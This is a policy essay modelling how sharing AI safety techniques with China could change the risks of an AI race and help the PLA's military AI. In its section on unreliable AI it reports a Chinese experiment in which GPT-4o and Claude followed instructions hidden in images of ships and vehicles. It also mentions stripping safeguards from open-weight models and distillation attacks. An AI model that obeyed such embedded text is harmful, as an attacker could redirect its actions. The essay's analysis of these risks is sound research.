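Suppose American researchers share a technique that halves k. If the developer kept its old speed, the risk would fall to 2%. But its best speed is now 0.8, which carries an 8% risk. Speeding up is in the developer's interest, because its expected payoff doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Its neighbours are worse off, because they face twice the original risk and receive none of the benefit.

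The result changes if something other than fear of disaster limits the speed, or if going faster brings diminishing returns. The table compares three cases.

| What the developer faces | Speed before sharing | Risk before | Speed after | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every gain in speed is worth the same (bv) | 0.40 | 4% | 0.80 | 8% |
| The same, but scarce chips hold speed at 0.4 | 0.40 | 4% | 0.40 | 2% |
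| Each gain is worth less than the last (b·ln(v)) | 0.63 | 10% | 0.89 | 10% |

In the last case, the rival developer would work 41% faster, which would cancel the whole safety improvement and leave the United States no safer.

Other formulas give similar results. In *Notes on risk compensation*, a developer avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−C/S), where C is its AI's capability and S is the amount of safety work others have done. If the developer considers life without AI as bad as catastrophe, it raises C in step with S, and the chance of survival stays at 37% regardless of S. If it considers life without AI better than catastrophe, more safety work can lower the chance of survival, because a developer that had been too frightened to build AI starts building it. In aviation, safety work first increased the number of crashes by making flying common. If aeroplanes still crashed as often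 as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

### What chip limits can and cannot do

The effect of sharing safety techniques depends on what limits the rival's speed. If China develops AI slowly because it fears accidents, a safety technique removes one reason for caution. But if it is slowed by a lack of chips, the same technique makes its AI safer without speeding up development. American chip controls and safety sharing could therefore complement each other, although people often present them as opposite policies.

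Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the same effect in a model of competing AI companies. A company is at a "performance boundary" when further performance gains would be prohibitively expensive, and at that point safety improvements always reduce risk. So safety research helps most when the recipients are careless and already going as fast as they can. Small improvements are more likely to backfire with cautious developers, who could still go faster.

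This argument for combining the two policies works only if the chip limit holds. In the worked example, sharing reduces the risk as long as the developer's speed stays below about 0.57. A shared technique that also gave the developer 41% more speed from the same chips would cancel that reduction. Some safety research does lead to more efficient designs, as work on induction heads did. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that its model ignores this possibility. The limit must also be tight enough to matter, which is less certain now that better algorithms can partly replace chips.

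A developer can also speed up without getting more chips. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. They start with 50% on capability research and 5% on safety, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a published scenario. If a rule raises the safety share to 25%, the laboratories take computing power away from customers and put 75% into capability research. The risk still falls, to 53.6%. If safety research instead becomes 1.25 times as productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the old pace, but it falls only to 66% because the laboratories speed up. Across the cases with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. These are scenario calculations, and the model leaves out foreign rivals,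 but they show how a race could cancel part, but not all, of a safety improvement.

Chip controls could even make a race more dangerous by reducing safety work. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. In their model, performance p grows as X^β, where X is the computing power used for performance. Safety grows as Y^α·p^(−θ), where Y is the computing power used for safety and θ measures how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe. If the competitors are identical, more expensive computing power makes the race safer only when θ is greater than α/β. When θ is below α/β, the higher price reduces safety work by more than it reduces the need for it. If α and β are both 1/2, for example, θ must be greater than 1 for the higher price to make the race safer.

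Those results are for a price that rises for everyone, whereas export controls affect one side. Jensen and colleagues also varied the price of chips for one competitor alone. Lowering that price reduced safety at first, unless θ was low. Safety rose again once the favoured competitor was so far ahead that it could stop worrying about its rival.

Sharing safety results could make up for some of the safety work that a laboratory lacks the chips to do. But the laboratory might then cut its own safety research and use the freed chips to make its models more capable. *Notes on risk compensation* calls this crowding out, and it can happen even if the laboratory deploys its systems as cautiously as before.

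Unlike a safety technique, a warning can reduce risk without making the developer's systems any better. Suppose the developer in the worked example believes that k is 0.25 when it is really 0.5. It chooses a speed of 0.8, and the true risk is 16%. A convincing warning would bring the speed back to 0.4 and the risk down to 4%. This is an argument for an incident channel, and for sharing evidence of danger before sharing remedies.

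The two policies are less compatible politically. Several of the models below include enmity, meaning how bad it is for one side if the other wins, and in those models more enmity never makes the race safer. If controls convinced Chinese leaders that losing to the United States would be a disaster, the controls could increase China's willingness to take risks, which they were meant to limit.

### Making recklessness safer or caution cheaper

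The developer in the worked example has no rival, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a dangerous technology successfully. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge and has a chance of moving up in each round. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −e, where e, a number between 0 and 1, is the enmity between the states.

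Stafford and colleagues consider a case in which one state leads and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. If each use of the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, both states can hold back by waiting and, if the laggard catches up, deploying only the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the total risk of the race, even though each use would be safer. Only much larger improvements would bring the total risk back down.

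Such a reversal becomes less likely as enmity rises, because bitter rivals take the risk anyway, so making the technology safer reduces the harm. Someone who believes that China would accept almost any danger to avoid American dominance should worry less about risk compensation and more about the race itself. Stafford and colleagues advise researchers that it is sometimes better to hold back partial results until they can reduce the danger substantially. Another option is to make a weaker version of the technology safer, so that states choose it over the powerful one.

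Experts disagree about how often a safety improvement would raise total risk. Modeling Cooperation, whose web app uses a model that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe helped create, considers this result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It would require both an improvement that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. *Notes on risk compensation* predicts that extra risk-taking will more than cancel the improvement in some cases, but will usually cancel only part of it.

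An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), shows why the type of safety technique matters. In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose s = μ/(e·n), capped at 1.

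For two teams with μ = 1 and the greatest enmity, e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk falls to zero. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider shared safety techniques, but in their formula, a technique that halved the speed a team loses by taking precautions would have the same effect as doubling μ. It would also cut the two teams' risk from 50% to zero, even at the greatest enmity. By contrast, the technique in the example from Stafford and colleagues encourages recklessness by making it less dangerous.

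*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries choose too little safety because each cares about its power relative to the other. The argument assumes that safety work slows the growth of capability, so a shared technique that removed this slowdown would also remove the dilemma.

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes both kinds of technique. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge covers. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

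Let h be the rate at which disasters strike beyond the safe point, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If h is constant and below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, and racing is an equilibrium. If h is above (1 − g)α, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between those two values, the firms may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

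With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At h = 1.2, the firms have reason to keep to the safe pace. A technique that cuts h to 0.4 makes disasters beyond the safe point rarer, but it also starts a race. If h stays at 0.4 and a different technique raises g to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The firms can then keep to the safe pace again, because they give up little by waiting for safety knowledge that advances almost as fast as they could. By this reasoning, the United States would do better to share methods that speed up researchers' understanding of new models than methods that only limit the damage from a reckless deployment.

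### Knowing how far the rival has got

Cooperation can also reveal how advanced each side is, either directly through a joint test or incidentally through a warning about a dangerous model. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can be harmful. In their example with two bitter rivals, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability, because a team that learns it is weak cuts corners to compensate. The risk is also 67% if each team knows both teams' capabilities, because teams that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead.

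*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. If the two sides' performance is k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(m·k₁)/(e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 each side has an even chance, and at m = 6 a side with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In the paper's main example, openness about both sides' capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Openness leads states to compete less if they discover a wide gap, but to cut corners on safety if they discover a narrow one. The second effect is stronger only when a small lead is very decisive.

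Two Cold War episodes illustrate how knowing a rival's strength may slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of the real numbers might have prevented the rush. But when the Soviet Union openly launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States saw that the race was close and sped up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to explain their model, so the cases don't test it. Today's AI race is also close, so comparing exact test scores could do harm if both governments believe a small lead will decide the outcome.

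Fudenberg and Koh reach a more favourable conclusion about openness. In their analysis, firms can see and respond to each other's actions, so each can keep to a safe pace as long as its rival does. If a firm can hide new AI models for some time before releasing them, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from cheating. When the danger is moderate, firms hold back only if this delay is short enough. The delay matters in practice because Anthropic already keeps some of its strongest models private.

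The two conclusions differ because states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other. Rivals may learn from disclosure alone that they are close enough to race. When disclosure is part of an agreement to go slowly, it lets each side check that the other is complying.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as a single decision-maker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a two-power race, acknowledges that it assumes identical players and omits private companies and smaller states. The number of racers can matter a great deal. In Gan's model, adding a third laboratory raises the share of computing power that each laboratory puts into capability research from 11% to 50%. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might do little to reduce such competitive pressure among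 companies within each country.

Domestic politics are almost entirely missing from these models. After a serious accident, a government might tighten its rules to calm the public, or its army might persuade it to press on. Emery-Xu and colleagues do consider the type of government. They assume that democracies care more about preventing disasters, because democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy racing against an autocracy cuts its own precautions more than it would against another democracy. But the assumption may not fit China, whose leaders have their own reasons to avoid losing control of AI.

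Most of the models also assume that a disaster harms both rivals equally. Stafford and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and their main results still held. A real accident might do most of its damage in one country and some in others. In the worked example, L covers only the developer's own losses. If an equal amount of harm fell abroad and the developer had to pay for that too, L would be 10, and before any sharing the developer would choose a speed of 0.2 and a risk of 1%. Requiring compensation for harm abroad might therefore reduce risk without any exchange of technology, if China believed it would really have to pay.

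### Evidence from outside the models

*Notes on risk compensation* cites no estimate of the effect for AI. In other fields, studies of NASCAR, the American motor-racing series, found a large effect, while many studies of other activities, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's work, found little or none. The results may differ because taking more risk brings a bigger gain in some activities than in others. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is much more likely to win, while an ordinary driver only gets home a little sooner. An AI developer in a close race is more like the racing driver. Drivers also take time to notice that their cars are safer, so a study that ends too soon can miss the effect.

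RLHF may be an example in AI. It makes models more reliable, and *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that this may have made some laboratories comfortable with releasing more capable ones. A commenter on the essay objected that developers had little restraint to lose, and the author largely agreed but thought that this could change. Since then, at least one developer, Moonshot, has held back by deliberately weakening the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. If Moonshot obtained a reliable way to stop criminals from misusing its models, it might leave those skills in next time.

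The closest thing to a direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people played a game as companies in an AI race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models and explains the rules. In each round, a player chooses either safe development, which costs money and advances one step, or unsafe development, which advances one and a half steps and adds to the player's risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds. Whoever is ahead wins a prize, but may then suffer the setback.

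The experimenters set the maximum risk of a setback at 60% for some players and 90% for others. If lower risk made players much less careful, those facing 60% should have made more unsafe choices, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their position in the race mattered more, and falling behind led them to take risks. The game is only a rough guide to the two governments, since a setback hurt nobody except the winner and even the lower risk was very high. But if governments behave like these players, believing it was losing would do more to make China take risks than having a safety technique would.

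## How China's military uses AI and what safety cooperation would add

Civilian companies, not the government, build China's most capable AI models, and the PLA buys or downloads them. The PLA could therefore end up using a safety technique that a Chinese company learned from Americans. The technique's value to the PLA would depend on how the PLA already uses AI, what keeps it from using more, and what it can get from other sources.

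### From civilian firms to the PLA

China's leaders have tried to connect civilian and military industry since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of his defence policy. Under it, the government has lowered some barriers that kept civilian firms from competing with state-owned arms makers. Officials now use the term less often in public, but *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) finds that the goals have stayed the same.

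To find out who supplies the PLA, McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts. They used language models to pick out the relevant notices and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes drones, robots and virtual reality as well as language models. The PLA published 1,249 such notices from May to December 2024, 20% more than in the same months of 2023.

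Private firms won the most contracts, but state-owned companies won the most money. Of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, and those with a listed price totalled $100.8 million. State-owned companies won $242.9 million, and their average contract was more than four times as large. The state-owned company with the most contracts was China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a maker of military electronics, which won 90. Research institutions, mostly universities, won 423 contracts. Almost half of those went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry.

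These figures are a better guide to who sells AI to the PLA than to how much AI the PLA has. The notices exclude classified purchases, and those that list a price total only $535.5 million, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on defence. Some of the "private" firms almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state. CSET had already found a similar pattern in 2021, when it identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010.

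The vast majority of the private firms and research institutions that McFaul and colleagues identified are not under American sanctions. An American university that checked its Chinese partners against the sanctions lists would therefore miss most of them.

The PLA can use a company's AI models without buying them from the company. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights (Luong, *Two Loops*, 2026), so a military unit can download a model and run it on a network with no internet connection. Two U.S. House committees found purchasing records that describe this arrangement, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In one request, the PLA wanted models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to work entirely inside an internal network, where staff would use them to develop software and AI agents.

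The PLA also uses American models. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese military intelligence tools were very likely using models from Meta and OpenAI, alongside Chinese ones. In July 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers were widely using distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, sometimes with American models as the source. Researchers in one PLA unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries to do the same work inside military networks. Reuters describes the unit as one for intelligence and cyber warfare. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) says it may belong to the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

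### What the PLA wants and what it already has

The PLA expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, according to the Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military, published in December 2025 and quoted by Deseret News (2026). The report also describes continued Chinese investment in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence and surveillance, according to DefenseScoop.

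*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024 in which PLA units described AI-related products they wanted to buy. The requests don't show whether a company delivered the products or whether soldiers use them. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so the PLA was probably trying out ideas rather than equipping whole forces.

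**Targeting.** American forces divide targeting into six steps: finding an object, identifying and locating it, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's requests concerned the first three. Many units wanted to combine data from satellites, sonar and other sensors to find ships and submarines, which would weaken an important American advantage in a war over Taiwan. Reuters describes a 2026 study in which China's Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated naval operations. This work has gone beyond planning, although simulated operations are much easier than combat.

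**Drones and robots.** One PLA unit asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology described shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, where it could help with navigation and targeting after the drone lost contact with its operators. The PLA has used armed robot dogs in drills, according to state media images cited by Reuters, but the images don't show how autonomous the robots are. In November 2024, the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout together for threats. Reuters could not find out whether anyone supplied them.

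**Command decisions.** PLA leaders doubt their officers' judgement and hope AI can compensate for its weaknesses. Units asked for systems that would predict political tensions from news, social media and business data, and help commanders plan responses to major events. In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The servers are tools for building a system, and Probasco and colleagues could not establish how far the PLA has adopted such AI.

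**Cyber operations.** *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes a March 2025 notice from a PLA unit seeking a cyber range, a network on which soldiers practise attack and defence. The unit wanted the range to work with DeepSeek and support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a similar notice but do not identify a real operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

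The PLA may nevertheless be able to move fastest from experiment to use in cyber operations, because a hacking model needs no new weapon to carry it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that in September an American developer tested the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu and found that it could build complete exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Two months before the test, American and British evaluators had found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the leaders in this skill. People associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau have also visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. The report expresses "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, but gives no account of what the visitors discussed.

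The clearest example of actual use is in aeronautical research. An engineer who had helped develop two of China's naval fighter jets said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek for this work, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. The foundation, an American research group, counted dozens of military procurement documents in six months that called for DeepSeek. These are a small part of what the PLA buys, since its purchasing website posts about 25,000 notices a day.

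### Why unreliable AI is less useful to an army

Chinese military researchers have described the limits of these systems. The Jamestown Foundation cites specialists at a PLA artillery academy who found that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous vehicles. The smaller V3 suited them better but reasoned less well, and sometimes gave unstable or dangerous advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other Chinese defence researchers complained of varying response times and of results they could not reproduce when the network was under stress. Some feared that officers would lose control of decisions if they couldn't see how a model had reached them.

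*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese journals and newspapers, as well as statements by senior officers. It found that many PLA decision-makers are beginning to recognise how hard it will be to integrate AI into their forces, and that doing so could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

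Errors compound when one system's output feeds the next. If an army automates all six steps of targeting and each step independently works 95% of the time, the whole sequence works about 74% of the time (0.95^6). If each step works 99% of the time, the sequence works about 94% of the time. An improvement that chatbot users would barely notice can therefore determine whether a weapon is worth using.

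An army also has to expect enemies to cause errors on purpose. Cheung describes an experiment by researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, one of the Seven Sons, who hid written instructions in pictures of military vehicles and ships. GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly followed the instructions. If a PLA drone used a model with the same weakness, an enemy might be able to turn the drone away by painting words on a ship.

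Testing is difficult too, and PLA-linked evaluators admit that their samples are small. If a system passes all 30 of 30 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would have to pass about 300 in a row. A company can collect that many trials from its chatbot's users in an afternoon, but a navy has far fewer chances to observe an American submarine that is trying to hide.

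Unreliability slows the PLA's adoption of AI but won't necessarily stop it. Some PLA theorists see these faults as reasons to test and supervise DeepSeek more, rather than give it up. The people who write journal articles also don't decide what the PLA deploys, and a commander preparing for a war in 2027 might accept a system that a cautious engineer would reject.

### Sorting safety techniques by military value

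If the PLA's main problem is unreliable AI, the safety techniques that improve reliability would have the most military value. The table sorts the main types of safety techniques by how directly they would address the problems PLA researchers describe.

| Safety work | What it could do for the PLA | Military value |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations | Show which model is the best hacker, and provide tasks for training it further | High |
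| Robustness, which keeps a system working when conditions change or an enemy interferes | Help target recognition to withstand camouflage, jamming and hidden text | High |
| Testing and evaluation methods | Show which systems are ready to use and where they fail | High |
| Control of AI agents | Let drones or hacking agents work with less supervision | Moderate to high |
| Interpretability | Ease worries about decisions that officers can't explain, if the methods become dependable | Uncertain |
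| Training models to refuse harmful requests | Very little, since an army would remove the refusals | Low |
| Agreed danger thresholds | Define which abilities call for caution, without improving any system | Low |
| Incident warnings | Report that something has gone wrong, without explaining how to build anything | Low |

The PLA already pays for some of this work. The contracts that McFaul and colleagues collected include some for testing and evaluation technology. For example, a state-owned drone maker won a contract to develop performance measures for a military drone's sensors. Probasco and colleagues found a request for four models that detect deepfakes (realistic forged recordings or images) and three datasets for testing such models.

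How much an American technique would help also depends on how closely the civilian task resembles the military one. In hacking they are almost the same, because a test in which a model tries to break into a company's server is also good practice for breaking into a power station's. Civilian safety researchers have no similar test for recognising submarines by their sound. They could teach the PLA how to design a fair trial, but textbooks already give general advice on that, and the PLA would still need its own recordings. An exchange between civilian laboratories could therefore pass on most of the value of a cyber evaluation, but only part of the value that robustness and testing have for the PLA as a whole.

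Training Chinese models to refuse harmful requests more reliably would make them less useful to ordinary criminals who use them through a company's website, but would neither help nor hinder an army that can alter the model itself. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's published model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

### What the PLA can get without safety cooperation

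American-designed chips are one source of the PLA's AI capability. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a military laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures. The United States does not allow companies to sell H100s to China, and 16 are far too few to train a frontier model. The PLA gains more from using models that companies such as DeepSeek trained on American-designed chips. McFaul and Bresnick therefore argue that slowing China's civilian laboratories also slows its military.

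Nobody outside China knows how much the PLA depends on these chips. McFaul and Bresnick could not tell how many it has received, and many of its notices require Chinese technology instead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. Reuters (2025) quoted an analyst who had found more contractors claiming to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's chips, but could not confirm this. Chinese civilian companies can still get American chips. The Trump administration began allowing licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, and CSET researchers wrote in September 2026 that large-scale smuggling was undermining the controls.

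The PLA can use an open-weight model as soon as it is published, and the United States cannot prevent a Chinese company from publishing one. Distillation can transfer particular skills from an American model to a smaller one that runs on a drone or a closed network. Cheung considers distillation important to Chinese AI but "not decisive". Reuters points out that a distilled model gains only some of the original's abilities.

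China also has the people to do this work itself. Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 of the AI contracts in McFaul and colleagues' data, and the Academy's Institute of Automation holds patents on drone clustering and air combat algorithms. Theft is the hardest source to measure because spies keep what they steal secret. Chinese hackers have broken into American telecommunications networks, so they may also be able to break into a laboratory's network, but there is no public estimate of how much stolen AI research has reached the PLA.

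Safety cooperation would add little to the PLA's raw capability compared with these sources. If every exchange between safety researchers ended, the PLA would still have the same models, chips and engineers. But the other sources mostly supply models or the means to build them, and the PLA's own researchers complain that such models are unreliable. A little help with reliability could therefore help the PLA more than another model would. For example, an engineer who already has four good language models would gain little from a fifth, but could gain a lot from a test that shows which of them will fail under jamming.

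The PLA does not depend on Americans to make its AI systems reliable. Its researchers can read published work on robustness, and they do their own. Cooperation could add knowledge that American laboratories and government testers have not published, above all the tasks they use to test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and the techniques for getting a model's best performance on them. An exchange that excluded these would give the PLA little that it couldn't get elsewhere, although help with controlling AI agents would still be a concern.

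### When an unreliable Chinese system endangers Americans

In a crisis, the United States may be worse off if the PLA's AI works badly, although the arguments so far assume that it benefits. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on AI advice could make Chinese commanders more likely to miscalculate and escalate. A system that reads thousands of news reports might mistake a routine American naval exercise for preparations to attack, and American diplomats, who are used to sending signals to people, might not know how to correct it. Probasco and colleagues recommend talks with China on the responsible use of these systems, although they doubt that the two countries will agree on anything binding. They also oppose relaxing the controls on chips, so people who want to hold back Chinese military AI can still favour talks about its dangers.

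Qi (2026), a Chinese scholar who teaches at Peking University, reaches a similar conclusion in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*. Qi writes that AI leaves commanders less time to decide and can mislead them with bad data or reasoning they can't inspect. On a fast-moving battlefield, an isolated incident could then turn into a military confrontation before anyone understood what had happened. Qi suggests that the two countries might eventually share some of their testing and validation practices.

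Better testing of China's military AI could protect Americans by reducing false alarms, but that benefit could disappear if the PLA then used the AI more widely. If a Chinese system assessed the situation around Taiwan once an hour and wrongly reported an American attack once in every 10,000 assessments, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 58%. If better testing reduced the error rate to one in 100,000, the chance would fall to 8%. But if the PLA then trusted the system enough to install it at ten headquarters, each making its own assessments, the chance of a false alarm at one or more of them would return to 58%. Officers might catch the mistake before it led to war, but they are less likely to check a system that has rarely been wrong.

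It also matters which of the PLA's systems become more reliable. An American commander would want its warning systems to be accurate, but not its anti-ship missiles. Some techniques would improve both. With a model that is better at telling warships from ferries, the PLA would be less likely to sink a ferry by mistake, but also more likely to hit the warships it targets. People who think a war is most likely to begin by accident have good reason to accept this tradeoff, but those who expect China to attack Taiwan deliberately do not, because most of the PLA's errors would then help the other side.

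Qi's proposal for a communication channel largely avoids this choice. The two militaries would use it to establish whether a strange event is a real malfunction, a deception by someone else, or a fault that is spreading. Each message would cover when the event happened, which sector it affected, who might be responsible and how confident the sender is, any signs of deception, and what the sender is doing to contain it. None of this would improve a targeting system. But a military that reported a malfunction would reveal to its rival which of its systems had failed, and it would have the most reason to keep quiet during a crisis, when the warning would be most useful.

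## What cooperation could cost or save American AI companies

A company that reports an AI failure reveals something about its systems, and its American competitors can learn from the report as easily as its Chinese ones. Cooperation would affect American companies differently. Chip sellers such as Nvidia want Chinese customers, while developers such as Anthropic compete with Chinese laboratories and would prefer them to have fewer chips. Other American technology companies pushed back when the Trump administration considered action against Chinese open-weight models, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington.

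### Trade secrets and the law on sharing them

The most direct cost of cooperation is the loss of trade secrets. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that showed a method to a Chinese laboratory without strict terms could lose that protection. Even a company with strict terms might have to ask a Chinese court to enforce them.

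The Center for American Progress argues that no country or company gains a lasting advantage from techniques for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and control (containing them when they don't), and that keeping these techniques secret only makes it more likely that someone else will build a system nobody can control. It wants both countries to publish this research. It says the United States would benefit even if China didn't reciprocate, because Chinese developers could build the techniques into open-weight models that people use everywhere. It does not extend this advice to any other American technology, citing China's record of appropriating foreign inventions.

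The argument is convincing for a technique that only detects an escaped agent, but weaker for a method of finding faulty training environments, because that method would also make a competitor's training more efficient.

Under the U.S. Export Administration Regulations, revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or has asylum. This "deemed export" needs a licence only if sending the same knowledge abroad would. An engineer in California therefore needs a licence to explain to a visiting Chinese colleague how to manufacture advanced AI chips, but usually doesn't need one to explain how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, because the control lists have detailed entries for chip technology but no general entry for methods of training AI.

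Americans need a licence to send almost any unpublished technology to certain organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, including Zhipu (Z.ai), which the department added in January 2025. Export regulations also restrict sharing know-how for developing "intrusion software", and this restriction could cover parts of a private hacking test, but they exempt reports of software vulnerabilities and help in responding to cyber incidents. An incident channel would therefore fit existing law more easily than a shared cyber evaluation.

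Publication removes most of these limits. The regulations don't apply to unclassified technology that anyone can obtain freely, or to fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. An American laboratory may post a safety technique online, where anyone, including Zhipu, can read it, but may need a licence to send the same technique to Zhipu alone if it is unpublished. This gives companies a reason to publish openly rather than exchange techniques confidentially, even though confidential exchanges would let them choose what each partner sees.

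For a time the government also had a specific export control on the trained parameters of closed models. The Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally rescinded most of it, including this control, in November 2026. The control would not have covered most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, which the company says took fewer operations to train. Officials still have other powers. According to the Center for American Progress, they used export controls in 2026 to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks.

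A 1979 agreement on science and technology covers research between the U.S. and Chinese governments. In December 2024 they renewed it for five years but narrowed it to basic research, and American officials said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. A joint project between CAISI and a Chinese state laboratory would probably need a separate arrangement.

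Some members of Congress want to go further and ban joint AI research. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese companies and universities. As introduced, it would make little distinction between research to improve AI models and research to keep them under control. The bill went to committee and will lapse in January 2027 if this Congress doesn't pass it. In 2025 the House also voted, in its version of the annual defence bill, to deny federal research money to scientists who work with certain Chinese institutions, but negotiators left the measure out of the final law that December.

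### Distillation

Chinese companies can learn from American models without any cooperation. A developer can distil a stronger model by sending it many requests and training a weaker model on the answers. If the answers include the stronger model's written reasoning, the weaker model also learns the intermediate steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique "widely used and legitimate", since laboratories distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. But the company complains that Chinese competitors used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

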